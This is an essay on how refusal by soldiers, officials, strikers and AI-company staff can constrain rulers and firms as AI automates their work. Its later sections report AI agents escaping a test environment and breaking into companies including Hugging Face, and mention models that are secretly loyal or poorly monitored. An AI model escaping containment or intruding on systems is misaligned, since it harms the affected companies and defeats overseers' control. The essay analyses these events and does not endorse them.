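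Large drones can need more people than ordinary aircraft. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people, including mechanics and video analysts, to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. AI can take over much of the video analysis, but people still have to load the missiles and repair the engine.

Ground robots are much less advanced. In Ukraine they mostly carry supplies, lay mines and evacuate the wounded. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers using only drones and ground robots, but the soldiers had surrendered under threat from machines carrying explosives. Police usually have to take people alive, including some who lock their doors or hide among friends. A ruler willing to kill everyone who resists needs far fewer human soldiers and police than one who wants resisters arrested.

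Officials' work resembles other office work, so the limits described in the previous section also apply to it. AI can process a routine tax return more easily than a disputed one that depends on a conversation with a neighbour. But a government can automate an unjust policy without advanced AI. From 2015, under the "Robodebt" scheme, Australia's government compared welfare records with averaged tax data and demanded repayment of debts that often did not exist. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated system sent about that many letters a week. Courts and public pressure ended the scheme, but only after the government had demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

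A shortage of officials also limits what rulers can do. Forethought notes that governments often don't use all their legal powers because they lack staff. A government with unlimited AI officials could audit every opposition donor, and each audit might be legal.

Officials also sometimes refuse outright. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, and the third in line carried out the order that evening. The resignations caused a public outcry, and Nixon left office ten months later. If an AI system had carried out the first order, there would have been no resignations to alert the public.

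Like the previous section's estimates, the ranges below are rough and assume rapid progress. They are estimates of when a small loyal group could run each kind of work, which would happen before the work needed nobody.

| Kind of work | What people still do in late 2026 | Time until a small loyal group could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Follow up alerts and question suspects | 1–5 years |
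| Administration | Settle disputed cases and correct errors | 3–10 years |
| Attacks from a distance | Approve targets, and launch and service drones | 3–10 years |
| Policing | Arrest people, search buildings and guard prisoners | 10–20 years |
| Repair and supply of machines | Almost all of the physical work | 10–20 years |

### When a small loyal force is enough

A ruler could escape an army's control without automating the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, all with human soldiers.

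In an invented example, a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and needs 60,000 of them to put down an uprising. Of the 100,000, 10,000 would obey any order and the other 90,000 might refuse. The table shows how many soldiers he needs as machines let each one do more.

| Work per soldier, with machines | Soldiers needed | Share of the doubtful 90,000 who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 56% |
| 2 | 30,000 | 22% |
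| 3 | 20,000 | 11% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0% |

Without machines, the uprising succeeds if a little under half of the doubtful soldiers refuse. If machines let each soldier do the work of three, it succeeds only if about nine in ten refuse. If each can do the work of six, the ruler survives even if all the doubtful soldiers refuse, although the army still needs 10,000 people. The ruler could dismiss the rest or keep them for parades and other unimportant duties.

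Machines could also stop refusal from spreading. Suppose the ruler replaces the sixth of the ten commanders in the earlier example with a unit of obedient robots. The first five commanders still refuse. The seventh was waiting for six refusals but sees only five, so he obeys, and so do the three after him. The ruler keeps half of his army by automating a tenth of it. If he had replaced the first commander instead, nobody would have refused.

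The 10,000 loyal soldiers would each have more leverage than before, like the last specialists in a nearly automated economy, and would probably use it for their own benefit. In Rome, the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder. This risk would give a ruler good reason to keep automating.

The example assumes that the ruler knows who is loyal, but rulers often misjudge this. Rajoelina had tried to fill his army with loyalists. AI surveillance could improve a ruler's guesses about loyalty by reading soldiers' messages, but soldiers who knew about it would get better at hiding their views. Machines also have to work in the confusion of a real uprising, and a ruler would be taking a risk by relying on a force he had never used against a large crowd.

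### Technicians, suppliers and cheap drones

Automated forces need people to repair, supply and update them, and these people can refuse too. CAPSAT's role in Madagascar suggests that support staff can matter as much as infantry, although its soldiers also had guns and the backing of a crowd. Technicians are easier to screen than an army because there are fewer of them. They also may not know what the machines they service will do, and they don't have to watch them do it.

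Suppliers also have leverage. In 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to turn on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to use naval drones against Russian ships. A ruler who relies on another country's chips, motors or satellites could be refused too. But putting down an uprising takes far fewer machines than fighting a war, and a government could stockpile enough for a few weeks. The Starlink decision was also made by one businessman, not the public. A ruler who depends on AI companies instead of soldiers still depends on other people, but on a smaller group of them.

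Hackers might turn automated forces against their owner. Forethought treats this mainly as a way for a small group with superior AI to seize power, and ordinary protesters would be much less likely to have such AI. If rulers allowed it, developers could also train military AI to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers give today.

Cheap drones may help a government's opponents too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that building a swarm of drones currently costs much less than defending against one. It also calculates that an insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth could fit inside one large aircraft hangar. After Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, resistance fighters bombed its outposts with modified commercial drones and helped capture large areas. The army later bought more drones and jamming equipment and retook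 some of the territory.

Amodei doubts that opponents could keep up for long, because he thinks only comparably powerful AI could counter a state's best drones and surveillance. A movement that arms itself with drones while most soldiers are still human could also lose their sympathy, and with it the best chance of persuading them to refuse orders. Soldiers who come under attack have a reason to shoot back, and violent campaigns in Stephan and Chenoweth's data succeeded half as often as nonviolent ones.

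## What can strikes still achieve while automation is under way?

Workers can still win higher pay, job guarantees and limits on particular uses of AI by striking, as long as their employer can't cover most of the lost output. They have seldom won a say in whether the employer automates. The main disputes since 2023 have been with companies that use AI, and none has given workers any control over how AI companies build or release their models.

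### What gives a strike force

An employer settles a strike to avoid losing more money. Its potential loss depends on how much each day's stoppage costs, how quickly and cheaply it can replace the strikers, how long they can live without pay, and how many workers take part.

In an invented example, a company loses $10 million each day its 10,000 workers all strike, and the workers' savings would last 50 days. If the company refuses to settle, it loses $500 million, so it gains from any concession that costs less. The table shows how this $500 million limit falls when AI can cover part of the stopped output, assuming the AI costs nothing extra to run.

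| Stopped output that AI covers | Loss per day | Loss over 50 days | Largest concession worth making, per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million | $500 million | $50,000 |
| 20% | $8 million | $400 million | $40,000 |
| 80% | $2 million | $100 million | $10,000 |

The workers would probably settle for less than the limit, because they also lose wages every day of the strike. The company can also lower the limit without AI. If it could train replacements for everyone in ten days, it would lose only $100 million, the same as if AI covered 80% of the output for the full 50 days. But AI that can do 80% of the *tasks* may cover far less than 80% of the output, because work can stall at the tasks it can't do.

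Staying on strike is hard even for people whose job is to support strikers. Staff of the Writers Guild of America West, a Hollywood writers' union, went on strike against the union in February 2026. By early April, the strikers had lost their health insurance, according to the staff's own union (Michigan Public, 2026).

A say in decisions can be harder to win than money. Suppose the union demands a veto over new machines that would save the company $300 million. The company would accept the veto to avoid losing $400 million in a strike, but not to avoid losing $100 million. Better AI would reduce the losses from a strike and probably raise the savings from automating, so the company would have more reason to refuse. A union that expects AI to improve therefore has reason to put the veto ahead of pay.

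### Hollywood and video games

In 2023 Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days and its actors for 118. Writers feared that studios would use AI to draft scripts and pay people less to fix them, and actors feared that studios would reuse their faces and voices. The writers won a rule that text written by AI cannot count as source material, because treating it as source material would have reduced their pay and credit. Studios also promised to tell writers when material given to them came from AI. The actors won a right to refuse most uses of their digital replicas, and pay for the days they would otherwise have worked in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*. The actors' minimum pay rose by 7% in the first year.

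Video game performers in the same union, SAG-AFTRA, were on strike for 11 months from July 2024. ABC News' *Video game performers reach agreement with 80 video games on AI terms* reported that the union signed interim agreements for 80 games, so some performers could earn money while the strike against the largest companies continued. The performers won a pay rise of just over 15% and a requirement that companies get their consent for digital replicas. According to PocketGamer.biz's *Video games strike ends after 11 months as SAG-AFTRA ratifies new contract*, they can also suspend their consent to new AI-generated material during a strike.

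Without such a right, studios could replace striking actors with their digital replicas. SAG-AFTRA had told film and television actors in its *Contract Bulletin A.I. Digital Replicas* that a producer could use a replica during a future strike if the actor had consented beforehand. Their 2026 contract largely prevents this. Studios may not use a replica during a strike if they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). This term is unusual because it protects the actors' leverage as well as their income.

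The actors won less on synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that do not copy any identifiable person. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that studios ruled out a levy that would have made synthetic performers as expensive as human actors. Advertisers had accepted terms in 2025 that, according to SAG-AFTRA, remove the economic advantage of using synthetic performers. The studios agreed to use one in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define. They must notify the union and bargain with it, and an arbitrator can award damages larger than a human actor's pay.

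The actors got this contract without a strike, but it lasts four years instead of the usual three. The studios had asked for the extra year, and SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile. The studios' top priority was to avoid another strike like the one in 2023, so that strike was probably still helping the union win concessions three years later. But as *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger* points out, the union can't call a strike over synthetic actors until 2030. If AI-generated video keeps improving, a strike by actors may put much less pressure on the studios by then.

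### American ports

Dockers won more with a much shorter strike. On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They wanted a 77% pay rise over six years and a complete ban on automation. Employers had offered nearly 50%, and after three days they raised the offer to about 62%. The union then suspended the strike until January so that the two sides could negotiate over automation.

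The dockworkers' union and the employers reached a deal on 8 January 2025, a week before the strike could have resumed. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. According to press reports, employers may add semi-automated cranes if they hire a dockworker for each one. Almost 99% of the union members who voted approved the contract.

The dockers' strike was close to the 0% row of the table, since nobody else could unload the ships and importers could send only some of their cargo to other coasts. Bank analysts put the cost to the American economy at several billion dollars a day. Most of that would have fallen on importers and their customers, who pressed the government to end the dispute. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly took the union's side on automation. The result is therefore good evidence of what workers can win at a choke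 point with political support, but most workers are not in that position. The contract expires in September 2030.

### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robots

Hyundai Motor plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories. Its Korean union, which has about 40,000 members, demanded guarantees on jobs and working conditions in relation to AI. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that the union wanted a veto over the robots. In June, more than 86% of all members voted to authorise a strike (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

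Some headlines exaggerated how much the strike was about robots. The union also wanted a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit, a later retirement age and the return of dismissed workers. It held short stoppages from July and its first full-day strike in ten years on 21 August. Each worker was on strike for 60 hours in total. Industry sources estimated that Hyundai lost production of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won ($1.7 billion) in sales, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). Hyundai's own estimate was just over 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026).

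The workers won a package that their union valued at about 40 million won ($29,000) per member. Continuing the strikes through August seems to have added only a little of this. The final terms were roughly 4 million won per worker better than management's offer early that month, as reported in *Hyundai strike* (Williams, 2026). Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 technical workers by 2028, equal to little more than 1% of the union's membership. It dropped ten legal actions seeking damages from the union or freezing its assets, according to the Korean-language *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (헤럴드경제 미주판, 2026). About 62% of those who voted on 31 August accepted the deal.

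On AI, the union got only promises of talks and information. *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to discuss employment when Hyundai starts new businesses, and that Hyundai promised to share information about new projects. Hyundai's statement added that both sides recognised robotics and "physical AI" as essential to the industry.

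The union demanded a veto, but a strike in Korea can't easily stop Hyundai from testing the robots at its factory in the US state of Georgia, where it plans to use them first, from 2028. By the time the robots reach Korean factories, Hyundai will know how much of the work they can do, and may be able to use them to reduce its losses in a strike.

### Money, delay and a say in decisions

Most of what these unions won either slows replacement or makes employers pay for it. The port contract also stops employers from fully automating a terminal unless the union agrees to change the rules. The clause on synthetic actors is weaker, since a studio can go ahead if it is willing to argue its case and perhaps pay damages. Hyundai's promise is weaker still, because management can listen to the union and then do what it had planned.

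Unions can also sell control they already have over how work is done. In 1960 dockers on America's West Coast gave up many of the work rules that had kept machinery out, in return for about $29 million in pensions and guaranteed earnings. Employers brought in shipping containers, and over the following decades they needed far fewer dockers. The union did well for its existing members, but later generations could not reopen the bargain.

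None of these disputes was about control of AI itself. Hollywood's 2026 contracts come closest, because they cover the material that AI companies use for training. According to the Writers Guild of America's summary, a studio must tell the union if it licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system, and the union can ask to discuss the licence, including payment. The union can't block the licence. Outside collective bargaining, Microsoft and the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, announced a partnership in December 2023 in which Microsoft promised to take workers' views into account as it developed AI but did not give unions a veto.

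One reason is that AI companies don't depend much on the members of most unions. If every actor refused to work, the companies could still train models, although they might lose some data and customers. The companies' own staff could do more damage by leaving, but they have mostly acted outside unions. Also, none of these unions demanded political concessions from a government, whereas Poland's strikers did in 1988.

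### Do strikes speed up automation?

An employer learns from a strike how much it could save by not needing the strikers. In the invented example, machines that raised AI's coverage from 20% to 80% would reduce the loss from a strike by $300 million. If the company expected a one-in-ten chance of such a strike each year, the machines would be worth $30 million a year to it, on top of any savings on wages. Even a successful strike could therefore lead the company to automate sooner, which would bring forward the point at which workers can no longer win one.

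Employers have sometimes responded to strikes by turning to new machinery. After strikes by Manchester's cotton spinners in the 1820s, mill owners asked the engineer Richard Roberts to invent a spinning machine that would need less skilled labour. He patented one in 1825, and the historian Kristine Bruland later used it as one of three cases in which labour conflict led to new machinery. But many mills were slow to adopt it, and the men who tended the new machines formed some of the strongest unions in Victorian Britain.

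An employer may automate to weaken its workers even when the machines lose money. In the 1880s the McCormick company in Chicago installed moulding machines at its reaper factory during a conflict with its skilled iron moulders. According to the historian Robert Ozanne, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the company abandoned them after about three years. By then it had broken the moulders' union.

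These cases show that strikes can speed up automation, but they don't show how often this happens. Historians chose them because machines followed the strikes. Broader evidence on unions points partly the other way. Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared American companies where workers narrowly voted to form a union with companies where they narrowly voted against it. Three years later, the companies with new unions were producing about 9% fewer patents. One likely reason is that owners invest less if they expect a union to claim part of the profit.

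That study measured inventions in general, so it is only indirect evidence about machines that replace workers. A union can claim part of the profit from a new machine only if its members are needed to run it. The threat of strikes could therefore shift investment away from tools that people use and towards machines that run without workers. There is little direct evidence about AI so far. Hyundai's dispute doesn't settle the question, because the company had announced its plans for Atlas before the strike and also faced American tariffs and competition from Chinese carmakers.

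The objection that strikes speed up automation is serious for strikes over pay alone. It is weaker if employers would automate almost as fast anyway, because workers who don't strike would then give up a pay rise and gain little time. If a settlement also requires advertisers to pay as much for a synthetic performer as for a human, they have less reason to switch, even if strikes have made human performers look less reliable.

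### The workers hit first may have the least power

AI threatened the jobs of writers, illustrators, voice actors and call centre staff before those of electricians. Many of the workers threatened first are freelancers or work in offices where AI can already do part of the work, and a strike by them would take weeks or months to hurt anyone outside their industry. Power workers have far more leverage, but employers are competing to hire them, so they have little reason to risk their wages for people in other jobs. By the time that changes, AI may have made strikes by everyone else useless.

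Dockers are an exception, because automated cranes threatened their jobs while the dockers could still close the ports. That combination may be rare. Governments could make it more common by letting workers strike on behalf of others, but American law bans most such action against outside employers, and British law bans sympathy strikes.

Sweden allows sympathy strikes. When mechanics at the carmaker Tesla went on strike in October 2023 for a collective agreement, dockers refused to unload its cars and electricians stopped servicing its charging stations. Tesla brought in replacement mechanics and moved cars into the country by road. Two years later it had still not signed an agreement. So workers with more leverage can use it to support others, but a wealthy company may prefer to bear high costs in one small market rather than set a precedent for its factories elsewhere.

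### Rebuilding workers' power by law

A government could instead give workers a say that does not depend on winning a strike. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, proposes that ministers require employers to disclose how they use AI and to consult their staff, or even negotiate with them, before introducing it. It also proposes new bargaining rights for unions and seats for workers on company boards.

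Many of the people most exposed to AI change jobs often or have no union, so IPPR also proposes "portable benefits" that workers would keep when they change jobs. A levy would pay into a shared fund, and each worker would have a digital wallet with money for union membership, training or legal help from accredited organisations. This would mainly help workers coordinate, but it would not make employers need their work for longer.

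Of these proposals, board seats come closest to power sharing. Germany already gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, although shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. But because these rights belong to employees, a company that replaced most of its staff would have few people left to represent, and people who lost their jobs to another company's AI would have no vote on that company's board. IPPR's proposals could give workers more influence over how their employers adopt AI over the next few years. To influence those who control the most capable systems, a government would have to extend similar rights to people who don't work for them.

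### Could anger over lost jobs lead to a ban?

The philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue in *Automation and Its Discontents*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, that unrest over lost jobs could build support for a lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, a much larger goal than a better contract. Their main concern is human extinction, and they offer this as an alternative to a proposal by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne to use AI accidents as warnings. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a fault they can fix, a large one might come too late, and there might be no warning accident at all. Mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss, and labour movements could organise against it in many countries at once.

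Sterri and Skjelbred think this would work only if people lost their jobs quickly. If automation is gradual, workers may blame themselves for not retraining, and elites can calm them with small concessions. They conclude that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation for a while and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a universal basic income.

They concede that this is ethically dubious, but consider it better than allowing accidents, since societies generally let employers replace workers with machines. They also warn that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Campaigners who had encouraged job losses would make poor allies for the unemployed. One group might have to speed up automation while another organised the backlash, and the plan could collapse if the public found out.

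Some worry that dangerous AI will arrive before mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors need to see profits, so companies must release products while they develop AI. But investors can also fund years of research because they expect profits later, and Sterri and Skjelbred also note that businesses have been slow to adopt AI. AI capabilities could therefore advance well ahead of job losses.

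Helping AI companies to automate faster, in the hope that public anger leads to a ban, would mean giving up leverage that workers have now for a backlash that might fail. The automation that makes people angry also takes away their leverage. People who have lost their jobs may persuade those who still do essential work to strike for them, but rapid automation would leave less time for this.

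## What can resignations and refusals inside AI companies achieve?

The staff of an AI company can overturn a decision within days by threatening to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. But they have never won a lasting say in how their employer builds or uses AI, and most of their protests have done the company little harm. Controllers depend more directly on these workers than on actors or dockers, but automation will probably end their dependence on AI staff first.

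### Scarce skills, eager rivals and shares

An AI company can't quickly replace someone who knows why its recent training runs failed, because few people write such things down. If several such specialists leave at once, expensive chips may sit idle while their colleagues work out what to do. Rivals pay a great deal for the same skills. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

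Rivals' eagerness to hire makes it safer to resign, but it also limits what resigning can achieve, because the employee's expertise stays in the AI industry. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month.

Owning shares also discourages employees from protesting. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in September 2026, and Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). An employee with $10 million in shares would lose $1 million if a walkout cut the company's value by 10%, even if she kept her job.

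### Four ways to impose a cost

A researcher who resigns deprives the company of her future work, which matters most if few others can do it. One who refuses a task stays in her job but delays a particular project, unless a colleague agrees to take over. Public disclosure can lose the company customers, recruits or the goodwill of regulators, even if the person speaking is easy to replace. A collective threat to stop work can succeed before anyone does so, since no company can replace most of its staff in a week.

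In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. The disclosure led OpenAI to drop those terms. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that in June more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better whistleblower protection.

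### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In June 2018, staff protests led Google to announce that it would not renew a Pentagon contract and to publish principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Under the contract, Google had agreed to help the Pentagon's Project Maven use AI to analyse drone video. About 4,000 employees, roughly 5% of the workforce, signed a letter against it, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win sensitive military work.

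This concession cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first and Google's parent company had taken in about $110 billion the year before. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from its principles, and its staff had no power to stop the change.

Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, employees occupied two of its offices over a cloud contract with Israel's government. Google fired at least 28 people and kept the contract.

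In 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed another letter on military AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement it had rejected. The signers urged both companies to resist. It made sense to organise across companies because the Pentagon can turn to another company if only one refuses.

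### OpenAI's staff and Sam Altman, 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, 738 of about 770 employees had signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. He was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

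OpenAI's staff were in an unusually strong position to threaten to quit together. About 96% of them signed, and they had little to lose by leaving because a single employer was ready to hire them all. The board could also grant their main demand immediately. Staff had a financial reason to sign too, because Altman's removal endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

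But the staff used their leverage to restore Altman's power rather than to share it. They gained no seats on the board, and they weakened the board itself, which was the only body that could dismiss him. Six months later Leike and the co-founder Ilya Sutskever left, and Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. OpenAI then set up a committee to advise the board on safety, with Altman as a member, according to Fortune (2024).

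A near-unanimous letter may also include people who felt they had to sign. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI later dismissed, says he refused to sign. This is only his account, and it does not establish that OpenAI dismissed him for refusing.

### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A week later, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

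On the first day 1,134 people signed, almost a quarter of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later passed 1,300. An early count quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used LinkedIn headcounts to estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

None of the signers threatened to stop working if the government did nothing. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, and both companies endorsed the statement. The signers didn't ask for a pause, and they disagreed about what should come next, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a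 panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

They appealed to the government because each company feared that rivals would overtake it if it slowed down alone. In August, Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed them and called for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly because of such concerns. But both were also investigating break-ins by their own models, and on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

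The statement was therefore closer to joint lobbying by staff and executives than to bargaining between them. If the government did everything the signers asked, officials and companies would gain a way to control the pace of AI, but staff would gain no formal say in it.

### A resignation that reached 100 million people

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credited him with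 uniting three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same legislation.

Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so losing Coxon, a researcher, probably did not delay its models noticeably. The departure hurt the company through publicity and through statements by two colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that senior staff were more worried than junior ones. Without these statements, Anthropic could more easily have dismissed Coxon as one unhappy employee.

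In the following days, several chief executives called for a slowdown, which drew more attention (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). On 12 September Altman promised to give independent evaluators more access to OpenAI. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes this as a response to safety concerns after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, so Coxon probably deserves only part of the credit. Altman could also withdraw the promise, as Google did with its ban on weapons.

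### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, October 2026

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. It has not published details of the alleged violations. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched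 on in their chats with a researcher at an outside safety organisation, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual".

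Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their joint letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, that she had received access for recruiting and that the IT department failed to remove it when she later asked. They write that she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so the researchers may have broken rules they thought they were following.

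They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and make clear how staff may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. The company did not announce that it would take the researchers back. On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

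Raising concerns only inside the company can achieve even less. According to the Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*, two employees warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep releases on schedule. The company faced immediate harm from a delay but not from ignoring the warning.

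The dismissals probably made future disclosure riskier, whatever the reason for them. Wang said staff who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders "could be next". Even someone who believes OpenAI's account may now hesitate to call an evaluator, because OpenAI has not explained exactly what the three did wrong.

### Would a strike by AI researchers delay anything?

*Stop pushing the bus*, a forum post from March 2023, proposes a strike in which AI researchers and developers would refuse to work on making AI more capable until safety research caught up. It compares them to people whose employer pays them for each step they push a bus full of children towards a precipice. The post argues that each person can simply stop, because nobody who keeps pushing will live to enjoy the money.

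One commenter replied that this wouldn't really be a strike. An employer can end a strike over pay by raising wages, but it can't quickly make safety research catch up, so the researchers would in effect be asking for different jobs or quitting. To use their leverage, they would need a demand the company could grant, such as access for outside inspectors or a staff vote before each major release.

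Another commenter thought that a strike by all AI researchers would delay progress but was unrealistic. As an illustration, if a company needs 12 months to develop a new model and a fraction f of its researchers stop work at the start, the delay in months is 12/(1 − fh) − 12, where h is the fraction of the research done by people. This assumes all the researchers are equally productive, nobody replaces the strikers, and AI's share of the work continues at the same pace.

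| Researchers who stop | Delay if people do all the research | Delay if AI does half | Delay if AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 months | 0.6 months | 0.1 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 4 months | 0.6 months |
| 95% | 19 years | 11 months | 1.3 months |

About 10% of Anthropic's staff signed the July statement. A strike by that many would delay a model by about six weeks at most, and by only a few days once AI did 90% of the research. The delay could be longer if the strikers included the only people who could do an essential task.

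Rivals reduce the effect further. If another company is one month behind and its staff keep working, a strike at the leading company can postpone the most advanced model by only a month, however long the strike lasts. If the strike succeeded at OpenAI and DeepMind, Anthropic seems at least as likely to continue as to pause, since it would have a chance to take the lead. One supporter of the strike guessed instead that Anthropic would also have to pause.

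A strike might influence policy even if it delayed nothing. Politicians have heard many warnings from AI researchers, and a researcher who gives up pay and shares is harder to ignore than one who signs a statement alongside the chief executive. Coxon's resignation is good evidence that one departure can attract enormous attention. But it came soon after AI agents had broken into real companies, and later resignations may seem less newsworthy.

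Publicity may not protect the strikers. In the comments on a similar appeal, *Do you work at an AI lab?*, one person warned that the company would fire anyone who went on strike. Another thought this unlikely, because even a few expensive researchers would create "a small media storm". But the October dismissals drew national coverage and a letter from Congress, and the three researchers still lost their jobs.

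Resigning also removes the people most likely to object next time. In the earlier example of the ten commanders, nobody refuses once the first one has gone. A chief executive who wanted a secretly loyal model would have less to fear if the most suspicious researchers had already left.

This is a strong argument for some worried researchers to stay, particularly those who could detect such a plan. It is weaker for people who work mainly on making models more capable, because by staying they speed up what they fear. If safety researchers leave, by contrast, the company may release its next model just as quickly, or sooner, because fewer people are asking for more tests. Their leverage comes mostly from what they know and whether outsiders trust them, so disclosure is more useful to them than a strike.

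### Will researchers lose their leverage before electricians do?

Tech workers in general have already lost much of the leverage they had a few years ago. JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, who spent years trying to unionise the industry, explain why in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026). Until about 2022, an engineer who disliked her employer could find another job within weeks, so companies offered generous perks and tolerated dissent. Then interest rates rose and companies cut costs. According to Tan, many also used layoffs to regain control over their staff, targeting groups such as AI ethics teams.

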